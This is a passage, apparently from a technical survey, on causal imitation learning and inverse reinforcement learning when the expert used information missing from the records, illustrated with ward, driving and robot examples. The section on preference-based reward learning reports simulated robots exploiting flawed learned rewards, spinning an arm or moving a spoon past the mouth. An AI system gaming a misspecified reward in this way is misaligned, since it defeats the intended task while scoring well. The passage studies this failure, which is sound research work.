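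All of this depends on the graph being right, and the learner cannot get the graph from the demonstrations alone. Kumor and colleagues call knowledge of the graph a fundamental requirement for any agent that operates with hidden variables. An analyst can test parts of a graph, because a missing arrow between two recorded variables often implies that they should be unrelated once certain others are held constant. The most important claim is that no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. It can't be tested with these data, which include neither the factor nor the outcome, so the analyst has to rely on knowledge of how doctors or drivers make decisions.

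### Several decisions in a row

In a longer task, a mistake in one decision can affect the next. Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to such tasks by working backwards. They replace the expert's rule for the last decision with the learner's, redraw the graph to match, and then do the same for the decision before. At each decision, either the learner must have information that blocks the backdoor paths in the redrawn graph, or the decision must no longer affect the outcome. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and give an efficient algorithm for finding suitable inputs.

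Under the second possibility, a later decision can cancel an earlier mistake. Suppose a consultant sees each new patient and marks the sickest as urgent, and a junior doctor later treats the marked patients. Before treatment, a blood test shows everything about the patient's condition that bears on survival. A learner that cannot see the patients has to assign the marks at random. If it then uses its own marks to decide whom to treat, it treats at random too. If it instead uses the blood test, and treats patients with each result as often as the hospital did, its mistakes with the marks no longer affect survival.

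Later decisions can also make an earlier gap in the learner's information do more harm. In another of their examples, reworded here, two hidden coins are tossed. The expert sees the first coin and reports it. The expert and the learner then both find out whether the coins match, and report that. The reward depends on whether the two reports together give the second coin correctly. The learner has to guess the first coin, so its reports are right half the time, while the expert's are always right. This happens even though each report looks easy to copy on its own, since the first is heads half the time and the second repeats what both have been told. The task passes an older test designed for calculating the effects of a sequence of actions.

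Giving the learner every variable it can observe, which Kumor and colleagues describe as the usual practice, can make its imitation worse. In a hypothetical ward, doctors treat patients whose relatives insist on it, regardless of severity, and a database records how often a nurse visits. Nurses visit more often when patients are sicker and also when relatives insist. A learner that copies the overall treatment rate gets the same results as the doctors. If it also uses the number of visits, it treats sicker patients more often, which the doctors did not do, so it is no longer imitating them. The change might save lives, but if the treatment were harmful, it would cause more deaths.

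### A driver who can see the brake lights

Unlike copying, IRL can produce a policy better than the expert's. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use two driving examples to show how hidden context makes this fail. A drone films cars on a highway from above, and the learner uses the footage to decide when a car should accelerate.

Their version of IRL does not use the noisy-choice model. It treats the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent chooses the reward function that makes this policy look worst next to the expert's:

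ν = min over π, max over R, of E[R under the expert] − E[R under do(π)]

If ν is zero or less, the learner's policy does at least as well as the expert's under every reward function the opponent could have chosen.

In the first example, nothing that matters is hidden from the learner. Accelerating always gives a good following distance, but the driver mistakenly fails to accelerate 10% of the time. The reward for a good distance is α, which is unknown but positive. A learner that copies the driver earns 0.9α on average. A learner that uses IRL infers that accelerating is better for any positive α, so it always accelerates and earns α.

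In the second example, the car in front brakes half the time. The driver sees its tail light and accelerates only when that car is not braking. The drone, filming from above, does not record the light.

| Car in front | Driver | Result for the driver | Result of always accelerating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes | Holds back | Good distance | Bad distance |
| Does not brake | Accelerates | Good distance | Good distance |

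The driver earns α every time. Copying now means accelerating at random half the time, which earns 0.5α. IRL does no better. To evaluate a policy it needs to know what each action leads to, and it takes this from the footage. Whenever the driver accelerated, the distance was good, and whenever the driver held back, the distance was good as well:

E[Y | X = accelerate] = E[Y | X = hold back] = 1

The learner concludes that both actions always succeed. Every policy then appears to earn α, and ν is zero, which is supposed to guarantee that the learner matches the expert. The learner might then choose to always accelerate. But E[Y | do(accelerate)] is actually 0.5, so it would earn 0.5α and speed up behind a braking car half the time.

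Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which IRL is safe despite hidden context. The learner finds a set of inputs that satisfies the sequential criterion, then removes inputs until removing any other would violate the criterion. With this minimal set, the learner can calculate from the data how often any policy would lead to each combination of actions and inputs, and can then use standard IRL algorithms. A learner that only copies the frequencies in the data does not need a minimal set, and an extra input may do it no harm. But IRL also has to evaluate policies that nobody has tried, and an extra input can make their results impossible to calculate.

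How far IRL can improve on the expert depends on what the learner already knows about the reward. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, a driver accelerates at random and succeeds half the time, while the IRL learner succeeds every time. The learner knows in advance that the reward has the form αx + βz − γxz, where x is 1 for accelerating, z is 1 for one of two traffic conditions, and 0 < α < γ. Accelerating therefore raises the reward by α when z is 0 and lowers it by γ − α when z is 1. These assumptions determine the right action in both cases, so the demonstrations don't affect the learner's choice. A learner that made a wrong assumption about the reward could do worse than the driver.

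These criteria are also hard to apply to large tasks. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) report that finding the right inputs becomes impractical when tasks are long and have many variables. They also report that the earlier algorithms perform poorly on such tasks, and they propose two replacements.

### Why there is no general guarantee

*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can guarantee to match the expert when hidden context can't be ruled out anywhere. A Markov decision process is a sequence of decisions in which the current state summarises everything about the past that matters for the future. In the paper's version, hidden context at each step can influence the expert's action, the reward and the next state. If every combination of state, action and reward has some chance of occurring,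 there is an environment that would have produced exactly the same demonstrations, and in which every policy based on the recorded state does worse than the expert.

The proof uses bounds, which are easy to calculate for the ward. Of the 580 treated patients, 363 survived. If the hospital had treated all 1,000, those 363 would still have survived, and the data say nothing about the other 420. Survival would therefore have been between 36.3% and 78.3%. By the same reasoning, survival with no treatment would have been between 36.6% and 94.6%. The true figures, 75% and 62%, lie inside these ranges. In general, if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the expert takes action *x* in state *s* with probability P(*x* | *s*) and earns *r* on average when doing so, the true reward for the action lies between

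*r* × P(*x* | *s*)  and  *r* × P(*x* | *s*) + 1 − P(*x* | *s*).

The width of this range equals the share of cases in which the expert did something else, so more data of the same kind doesn't narrow it. Manski published bounds of this type in 1990.

Under the doctors' choices, 729 of the 1,000 patients (72.9%) survived. The data are consistent with a ward where the doctors chose perfectly, every survivor would have died under the other choice, and the remaining 271 patients would have died either way. On that ward, treating everyone saves 363 patients, treating nobody saves 366, and treating at random saves a number in between. A learner without the doctors' information cannot rule out this possibility, so it is not guaranteed to match them. It may still do so, since treating everyone on the actual ward saves 750 patients, more than the doctors did.

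Ruan and colleagues then look for cases in between, where hidden context affects either the rewards or the transitions (how actions change the state) but not both.

| | Data reveal the rewards of actions | Hidden context distorts the rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data reveal the transitions | Standard IRL works | Guarantee possible, using bounds on rewards |
| Hidden context distorts the transitions | Guarantee possible, using bounds on transitions | No guarantee |

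In the two middle cases, the learner plans for the worst environment within the bounds and calculates the most by which it could fall short of the expert. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert only if this gap is zero or less. Suppose a driver earns an average reward of α in the fast lane, whichever of two actions they take there, and nothing in the slow lane. They spend 30% of the time in the fast lane, so they earn 0.3α on average. The learner knows how to stay in the fast lane permanently, using an action that the driver took there half the time. Hidden context may have made that action look better than it is, but its true reward cannot be lower than 0.5α, so the learner is certain to do better than the driver. If the driver had spent 70% of the time in the fast lane, they would have earned 0.7α on average, and the lower bound of 0.5α would not guarantee that the learner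 could match them.

The learner in this example makes up for its poorer information by reaching better states than the driver. That is impossible when there is only one decision, as on the ward, because the patients are the same whoever is in charge. An analyst can calculate the gap from the data, given the permitted reward functions. Demonstrations cannot confirm the assumption that hidden context affects only the rewards, or only the transitions.

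### Instruments, and the past as an instrument

Another way around the theorem is to use an instrument, a variable that shifts the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. Suppose the ward's drug deliveries are irregular, for reasons unconnected with its patients. Doctors treat 70% of patients when the shelves are full and 50% when they are not, and mortality is 2.6 percentage points lower when the shelves are full. If treatment helps every patient equally, it must lower the risk of death by 2.6 / 0.20 = 13 percentage points, a calculation that does not use severity. If treatment helps some patients more than others, the estimate applies only to those whose treatment depended on the delivery. If those patients were all mild cases, the estimate would be 2.5 points.

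Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use an instrument to learn the expert's rule instead of the effect of an action. The action therefore takes the place of the outcome, and the situation the expert was in takes the place of the treatment. They separate two kinds of hidden variable. One is information that the expert used and the data omit, which is hidden context in the usual sense. The other is noise that the expert did not know about either. The recorded action at time *t* is

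*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ, *u*ₜ) + *e*ₜ,

where *s* is the recorded state, *u* is the hidden context and *e* is the noise.

Their example is airline pricing. Experts set a profit margin in light of seasonal patterns and outside events that the dataset leaves out. The price passengers pay also depends on fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin and which the dataset also omits. If a rise in fuel costs pushes fares up and then reduces bookings over the next few days, the record will show high fares alongside weak bookings. A learner that copies the record may infer that the airline raises its margins when bookings fall, when the experts' real rule might be to cut them.

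To correct this, Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at one time is unrelated to the noise *k* steps earlier. If *k* is a week, fares and bookings from more than a week ago have nothing to do with today's cost shock, but they still help to predict this week's bookings. The older history can therefore serve as an instrument. Writing *h*ₜ for the whole history up to time *t*, the learner looks for a policy that satisfies

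E[*a*ₜ − π(*h*ₜ) | *h*ₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

In practice, the method first trains a model to generate the recent history from the older history, then fits the policy to the generated history.

The instrument removes the noise, but it doesn't supply what the experts knew. For that, the learner has to rely on traces in the history, such as a run of high fares that suggests a holiday season. The paper's bound on how far the learner can fall short of the expert keeps the two problems apart:

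shortfall ≤ T² × (*c* × ε × ν + 2δ)

Here T is the number of steps, *c* describes how sensitive results are to the noise, ε is the error in fitting the equation above, and ν measures the weakness of the instrument and increases with *k*. The last term, δ, measures how much of the experts' private information can't be recovered from the history. More data can shrink ε but not δ, so a learner with unlimited data may still fall short by up to 2δT².

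An analyst can use the data to check the assumption that the older history predicts the recent history, but generally not the value of *k*. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this, although statistical tests of independence can give indirect evidence about *k*. They also assume that the noise is added to the action, and they warn that their method does not suit every setting, particularly healthcare, where confounding is typically non-linear. These assumptions allow them to avoid the no-guarantee theorem. Even under these assumptions, the learner recovers only the best available approximation to the expert's rule given the history, and the experts' private information remains unidentifiable.

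### How much hidden context would change the answer

The bounds for the ward allow hidden context to be as strong as the data permit, while ordinary adjustment assumes there is none. Sensitivity analysis lies between these extremes and calculates how strong hidden context would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Cornfield's reply to Fisher about smoking was an early example.

For decisions about treatment, one common measure of strength is the number Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which hidden context can raise or lower a patient's odds of treatment compared with the odds in the record. The ward's record, without severity, gives every patient odds of 0.58 / 0.42, or 1.38. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden context. If Γ is 2, nobody's true odds are above 2.76 or below 0.69. This limits how different the untreated patients can be from the treated ones. Among the treated, 37.4% died. If the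 untreated patients had been treated as well, their death rate would have been at least half of that and at most double it, and the same limits apply to their survival rate. Repeating the calculation for other values of Γ, and for the opposite policy, gives these ranges:

| Γ | Deaths if everyone is treated | Deaths if no one is treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.4% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 29.6% to 50.6% | 9.1% to 20.3% |
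| 3 | 26.9% to 54.9% | 7.9% to 27.8% |
| 12.4 | 23.0% to 61.6% | 6.0% to 59.3% |
| No limit | 21.7% to 63.7% | 5.4% to 63.4% |

The treatment looks harmful until Γ reaches about 2.9, where the two ranges begin to overlap. An analyst who was sure that hidden context was weaker than this would conclude that the treatment kills people. On this ward the true Γ is 12.4, because the odds of treatment for mild cases are only 0.11.

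*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses this kind of analysis to choose a policy. Given a limit on hidden context, its method compares each candidate with a baseline, such as current practice, and picks the one whose worst possible loss against that baseline is smallest. Keeping the baseline loses nothing, so the method recommends a change only if it would be an improvement even in the worst case. This protection depends on the limit being right. Suppose the ward's baseline is to treat everyone. The method would keep that policy with Γ set to 3, but with Γ set to 2, which is too low, it would recommend treating no one, and deaths would rise from 250 to 380.

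An analyst cannot determine Γ from the data but can compare it with the influence of recorded variables. If age, for example, changes the odds of treatment by a factor of two, a hidden variable that changes them by a factor of 12 may seem implausible. This comparison may be falsely reassuring, because doctors can often learn more by looking at a patient than from anything in the database.

### What a complete record would leave open

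Even a learner with every fact the expert used would have to assume something about how the expert's wants lead to actions. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) study a learner that does not know in what ways a person is irrational. They describe the person's behaviour as the output of a planner, a process that turns a reward function into actions. The learner observes only the behaviour, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

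In the ward where severity is recorded, for example, the earlier fit described doctors who put a weight of −25.1 on death and −2.8 on the burden of treatment, and who usually choose the option they prefer. With both signs reversed, the doctors want their patients to die and enjoy burdening them, but usually choose the option they like less. Both kinds of doctor treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. A third kind wants nothing and follows those percentages out of habit. More records of the same decisions could not distinguish the three.

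Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. On the ward, the explanation that doctors want to kill their patients but are bad at it adds only a few minus signs to the sensible one. To exclude it, the learner needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, which it cannot get from observing behaviour. The learner here explains choices by inventing a way of choosing badly, rather than by inventing something the person knew, as hidden context lets it do for any choice.

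Most IRL methods avoid this by assuming a particular planner, but that assumption may be slightly wrong. To study the effect of such errors, Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare the three usual models of how wants lead to actions. They assume the learner has unlimited data but the wrong model. They count the inferred reward as good enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

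They find that the optimality model is highly sensitive to error, that Boltzmann-rationality tolerates at least moderate error, and that causal entropy maximisation falls in between. The ward example suggests why the first two differ. A learner that assumes the doctors are always optimal, and sees them treat 90% of severe cases but not the other 10%, has to conclude that they are indifferent between treating and not treating those cases. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality but is wrong about how reliably the doctors choose will overestimate or underestimate all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

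None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, which is how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Suppose someone likes apples and pears equally but cares about tomorrow only a third as much as today. They will choose one apple now over two pears tomorrow. A learner that assumes they care equally about both days will infer that they value one apple more than two pears. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that the right value can be hard to establish afterwards.

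None of the models is robust to a mistake about the dynamics either, meaning what actions lead to. An analyst can check the dynamics independently of anyone's preferences, for instance with a randomised trial, whereas a model of how people choose is much harder to test. Hidden context can mislead a learner about the dynamics, as it did the learner that took the ward's raw death rates at face value.

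## Simulated experiments with information withheld from the learner

Hospital records do not establish what the decision-maker wanted, what the decision-maker saw, or what each action does, but in a simulation the experimenter knows all three. Most experiments on hidden context therefore use the same procedure. The experimenter writes down a reward, trains or programs an expert to pursue it with full information, and records the expert's behaviour. The experimenter then deletes part of what the expert saw, gives the rest to a learner, and scores the result against the true reward. If a second learner gets the complete record, the difference between the two scores shows how much the deletion affected performance.

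### Measuring how much is missing

Benac and colleagues use a two-phase method to measure missing information as the smallest change to an inferred reward that would make the recorded decisions look right.

Phase one is ordinary IRL. It produces a single reward for all patients, which is the best explanation the record can support by itself. Phase two freezes that reward and gives each patient a private set of bonuses and penalties:

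reward for patient *n* = shared reward(*x*, *a*) + Σ closeness(*x*, μₖ) × *z*ₙ(*k*, *a*)

Here *x* is the recorded situation, *a* is the action, and the μₖ are reference points spread over the recorded situations. Closeness is 1 at a reference point and falls towards 0 further away, so each adjustment *z* affects only decisions made in similar circumstances. The algorithm balances making each patient's recorded treatments likely against a penalty for every adjustment it uses. The size of the perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of a patient's adjustments, averaged over all patients.

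This number is meaningful because the algorithm cannot improve its fit by changing the shared reward, and a further penalty stops it from changing its prediction for a patient with no adjustments. The adjustments also enter the reward directly, without a learned weight, because the algorithm could otherwise make them as small as it liked by raising that weight. The number still depends on settings such as how sharply the modelled choices respond to reward, so it is better suited to comparing versions of one task than to comparing different tasks.

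We can apply a simplified version of the calculation to the ward example. Suppose each patient's adjustment must be large enough for the model to give a 95% probability to the doctor's decision, which requires log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. Without severity in the record, the shared reward gives every patient log-odds of 0.32 in favour of treatment. Each treated patient then needs a bonus of 2.62 and each untreated patient a penalty of 3.27, so the average size of the adjustment is 2.89. With severity in the record, the shared reward gives log-odds of 2.20 in severe cases and −2.20 in mild ones. The 900 patients who got the usual decision for their severity need an adjustment of 0.75 and the other 100 need 5.14. The average falls to 1.19.

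Recording severity therefore cuts the perturbation by more than half. The method also counts the remaining 1.19 as possible missing information because it assumes the doctors chose almost optimally, but some of that remainder may come from the doctors' mistakes.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and real intensive-care records. In the table, a match is a decision that the fitted model also favours. The navigation rows include only moves made at junctions.

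| Task | What the learner sees | Match with ordinary IRL | Match with adjustments | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One junction, one hidden bit | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two junctions, one hidden bit | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two junctions, two hidden bits | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy | Two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
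| Chemotherapy | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the simplest navigation task, an agent moves up to the centre of a square and then goes left or right, depending on one bit of information that only the expert has. Ordinary IRL predicts the move at the centre poorly but predicts 99.9% of the moves elsewhere. The other two tasks add a second junction. The perturbation is about the same size as with one junction when the same bit governs both, but more than doubles when each junction has its own bit. Its size therefore depends on the amount of hidden information, not on the number of junctions that information affects.

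The cancer simulator covers 30 monthly decisions about whether to give chemotherapy for a slow-growing brain tumour. As the learner loses more measurements, the perturbation grows from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65. The adjustments also show where the record lacks information. With time as the only input, ordinary IRL performs poorly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method makes its largest adjustments near those months. Even the fullest version hides one tissue measurement, so Benac and colleagues do not report a useful check, which is whether the perturbation is close to zero, as it should be, when the record is complete.

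The intensive-care data come from 1,684 stays at a Boston hospital by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Giving the learner weak predictors as well as the time of the decision barely changed the perturbation (13.66 and 13.56), so it doesn't depend simply on the number of variables. Adding the remaining clinical measurements cut the perturbation to 5.63.

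Nobody knows the true answer for these patients. The perturbation of 5.63 may reflect things that clinicians noticed at the bedside, but different habits or mistakes among clinicians would also produce a perturbation. The method doesn't recover what anyone noticed. It fits each patient's adjustments to the same decisions used to calculate the match figures, so 89.4% measures how well the adjustments describe past treatment, and a new patient would have no fitted adjustments. A hospital could still use the size of the perturbation to decide whether to collect more data before training a system on its records, and use where the adjustments occur to decide which moments to ask its clinicians about.

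### Rewards learned from comparisons

Hidden context also affects rewards learned from people's preferences. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each pair of recorded attempts, a program marked the one with the higher true reward as better. A network learned a reward from up to 52,326 of these comparisons, using the same formula as the reward models in RLHF. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

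The learned rewards could fail badly even when they had every relevant input. On new pairs of attempts, they scored the better one higher 96.6% of the time in reaching and 92.8% in scratching. Yet robots trained on them succeeded in only 10% of reaching attempts and 1.3% of scratching attempts, compared with 82.7% and 97% for robots trained on the true reward. The learned rewards gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures.

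The reaching arm folded itself up and spun. In the recorded attempts, high joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward, and the robot exploited this by spinning faster than anything in the training data. In the feeding task, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward favoured continuing in that direction, past the mouth and behind the person's head.

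Joint speed is a distractor, an input that the true reward does not depend on. Removing distractors improved the reaching robot's performance almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is part of the true reward.

The clearest test of hidden context also used the feeding task. The true reward depends partly on whether the food ends up in the person's mouth or on the floor. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the learner could see the food. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the learner, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. A robot could therefore feed someone without seeing the food, but the learner needed to see it to work out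 why one attempt was better than another.

When information about the food was withheld, the learned reward put extra weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth, one joint angle and two motor commands. The true reward does not depend on the joint angle or the motor commands. Steinhardt predicted this kind of error in the drinks shop example.

Errors in the comparisons made the robots perform worse, but the usual test, the learned reward's accuracy on new pairs, didn't reveal this. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who chose noisily, gave slightly less weight to the early part of an attempt, skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, or got 10% of the answers wrong. Accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance collapsed. One learned reward with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. In one set of runs, the noisy raters mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs,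 yet collecting more of their comparisons seemed to make the robot worse.

Scratching was difficult for a different reason. A good scratch requires contact, limited force and movement since the last contact, and the learner had data on all of these. It failed even with error-free labels, more data and no distractors, until Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had taken place. Recording every fact that a rater used may therefore not be enough if the learner has trouble reconstructing how the rater combined them.

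### Working out the hidden context while acting

A learner that acts many times in the same environment can look for clues to what the expert knew. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, imagine a self-driving car trained on recordings of people who slow down when the forecast warns of ice. The car has no forecast, but it could detect ice from the way it slides. In the recordings, fast driving is good evidence of a clear road, because the drivers had seen the forecast. A car that has learned this association may wrongly infer from its own speed that there is no ice.

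Their simplest test shows how this error, known as a causal delusion, arises. A machine has five levers. The good one pays out three times in four and the others one time in four. The expert knows which lever is good and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. A learner that copies the expert, and remembers what has happened so far, in effect estimates which lever is good as follows:

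P(lever is good | history) ∝ P(lever is good) × Π [P(payout | pull, lever is good) × P(expert pulls it | lever is good)]

The product runs over every pull so far, with "payout" standing for whichever result occurred. The last factor is correct for the expert's pulls, since the expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the good one, but the learner's own pulls carry no such information. If the learner picks a lever at random and wins nothing, the odds that this lever is the good one, relative to any other lever, should fall to a third. But the formula also multiplies the odds by six because someone pulled the lever, so they double. A win multiplies them by 18 when it should multiply them by three. In both cases, the learner becomes more confident in the lever it has just pulled and tends to go on pulling it.

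The remedy is to drop the last factor and learn only from the payouts, which means treating the learner's own pulls as interventions. In more realistic tasks the learner doesn't have these probabilities, so Vuorio and colleagues let it explore the environment. Because the learner doesn't know the hidden context, its actions can't reveal that context, and a network trained on its experience learns to infer the context only from how the environment responds. The network then estimates the context of each expert demonstration, and the learner copies the expert's behaviour for each estimated context. Once deployed, the learner alternates between acting and updating its estimate of the context.

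On the lever task, ordinary copying reproduced the deluded formula closely, while the new method came close to the corrected one. Vuorio and colleagues then used three control tasks:

- a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls may be swapped
- a running robot, modelled on a cheetah, with a target speed known only to the expert
- a four-legged robot heading for a goal whose exact location only the expert knows

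Ordinary copying did much worse than a learner that had the hidden information. The new method matched DAgger on two of the tasks and came close on the third. DAgger asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner gets into. GAIL, an adversarial relative of IRL that rewards the learner for behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's, beat ordinary copying only on the lander. Unlike DAgger, the new method does not need the expert to answer questions, but it must practise in the environment, which would be unacceptable on a hospital ward.

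The size of the problem depends on how noisy the environment is. If the environment quickly reveals the hidden context, the learner has little reason to rely on its own past actions. Gokul Swamy and colleagues reported in 2022 that DAgger beat ordinary copying on a version of the cheetah task with no randomness. Vuorio and colleagues could not reproduce the gap, and suggest that the copying method in the earlier study may have had too little data. In this task, a signal tells the learner whether it is running too fast or too slow, and they had to make that signal random 20% of the time to produce a delusion.

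### Testing the past as an instrument

Shao and colleagues' method uses the history both as an instrument and for clues to what the expert knew. They compared it with methods that use the history in only one of these ways or in neither. One baseline copies the expert from the current state, another copies using the history, and a third, adapted from work by Swamy and colleagues, uses the instrument but not the clues. Each learner had 40 demonstrations of 500 steps from an airline-pricing task and three simulated robots.

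In the pricing task, both copying methods earned little more than a random policy. Using the history did not help them because the noise had contaminated it. Using the instrument alone removed much of the error, and the full method did best. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, since the learner then had to rely on older history. With noise lasting 20 steps, the full method did about as well as the instrument alone.

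Shao and colleagues also tested what happens when the user underestimates how long the noise lasts. The noise in these runs lasted 10 steps. A score of 1 matches an expert undisturbed by noise, and 0 matches a random policy.

| Assumed duration of the noise | Running robot | Airline pricing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 steps | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 steps | 0.69 | 0.39 |
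| 5 steps | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 step | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The robot still works with a moderate underestimate but fails suddenly with a larger one, whereas the pricing results get steadily worse as the underestimate grows. So a user who knows only that a small error did no harm on one task could be badly wrong about its effect on another.

The robot experiments also made the hidden context unusually easy to find. The expert knew a target speed that changed over time, which the demonstrations left out. But Shao and colleagues divided each recorded movement by the target speed, so that a learner could infer the target from how the recorded position changed. This is a fair test of whether the method can use a trace of hidden context, but it provides little evidence of how often real records contain one.

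### A compass in the wind

Some failures occur because a recorded variable is a poor proxy for a hidden one. Tagor and colleagues simulated a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid navigating mazes. The expert received the direction the ant was facing. The learner instead received a compass reading that depended on both that direction and a hidden wind, which also pushed the ant. For the humanoid, the learner received readings from a vibration sensor disturbed by earth tremors instead of the body's velocity. After training, the experimenters changed the pattern of wind or tremors.

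They tested four standard imitation algorithms, each in an ordinary version that used every available input and a causal version that left out the misleading sensor. Behavioural cloning simply copies the expert, and GAIL is the adversarial method that Vuorio and colleagues also tried. SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the learner's own, then applies reinforcement learning. IQ-Learn estimates the long-run value of each action, and these estimates imply a reward consistent with the expert's behaviour.

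The causal versions used the sequential criterion of Kumor and colleagues to choose their inputs. To make this criterion usable over a thousand or more steps, Tagor and colleagues assume that influences last only a few steps and that the causal graph looks the same at every step. The algorithm can then find the right inputs for a short stretch and reuse them throughout. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

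| Maze | Expert | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal SQIL | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Best ordinary version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 58.9 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 19.1 | 24.7 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

In the ant mazes, removing the compass turned total failure into results that sometimes exceeded the expert's. The humanoid results are weaker. Tagor and colleagues report that their two new methods, causal SQIL and causal IQ-Learn, achieve about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, but that average mostly reflects the easier mazes. Causal IQ-Learn reaches only 57% of the expert's rate in the medium humanoid maze and 43% in the large one, where ordinary cloning did better.

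Before the wind changed, the compass was a useful clue, so the ordinary versions performed about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better. Testing them under those conditions would not have exposed the problem. The causal versions avoided it because the experimenters had built the environment and could give them a correct causal graph. Even with the graph, the causal versions did not recover the ant's direction. They learned to act without it, using the ant's position, joint angles and velocities.

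### Simple secrets and competent experts

The hidden variables in these experiments are mostly single quantities chosen by the experimenter, such as a bit, a lever or a target speed. Vuorio and colleagues also assume that the hidden context stays the same for a whole episode, and acknowledge that this may not hold on a long drive over changing roads. A doctor may notice dozens of things about a patient, which may change from hour to hour and never be recorded. A method's success with a hidden target speed is weak evidence that it would work when the hidden information is this complex.

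The experts are usually programs trained to maximise the true reward, so they are close to optimal by design. Even when the humanoid expert fails, it is because the maze is hard, not because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Experiments with these experts can easily test whether a method finds hidden context, but not whether it would mistake human error for hidden context, because the experts rarely make such errors.

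Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, varied the experts' competence. Their learner uses demonstrations to estimate how the hidden context varies, then tries actions and observes the rewards. In one test, it plays a machine with ten levers after seeing 1,000 pulls by experts who knew the payout rates of their own machines. The score is the total payout lost by not always pulling the best lever.

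The demonstrations were most useful when the hidden context made little difference. The learner lost 0.7 on average when the same lever was best on most machines, and 24.5 when the best lever varied widely. In a separate comparison that varied the experts' competence, a version of the learner that expected moderately noisy experts lost 9.1 when the experts were perfect and 22.8 when they pulled levers at random. A learner that knew the true distribution of machines lost 8.5.

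Balazadeh and colleagues also gave the learner wrong beliefs about how noisy the experts were, which the noisy-choice model represents with the number β. When the experts were noisy (β = 1), the learner's loss was 13.4 if it knew this and 25.0 if it thought they were almost perfect (β = 10). A learner with that wrong belief has to attribute most of the variety in the experts' pulls to differences between machines, when much of it comes from mistakes. Underestimating the experts did no similar harm. With perfect experts, the learner lost 9.1 when it expected noisy choices and 11.2 when it expected almost perfect ones, a difference within the margin of error.

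## Hospital records: treatment effects, learned policies and doctors' priorities

Randomised trials have measured the effects of some drugs, so analysts can compare those results with estimates from hospital records. The two often differ, even after careful adjustment for confounding.

### Zidovudine: a reason for treating that changes over time

The records of the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study make zidovudine, an early HIV drug, appear to raise the risk of death. *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) analysed 2,178 HIV-positive men from that study who did not have AIDS and were not taking antiretroviral drugs at the start. By the end of follow-up, 1,296 had started zidovudine and 750 had died. Men taking the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of men not taking it.

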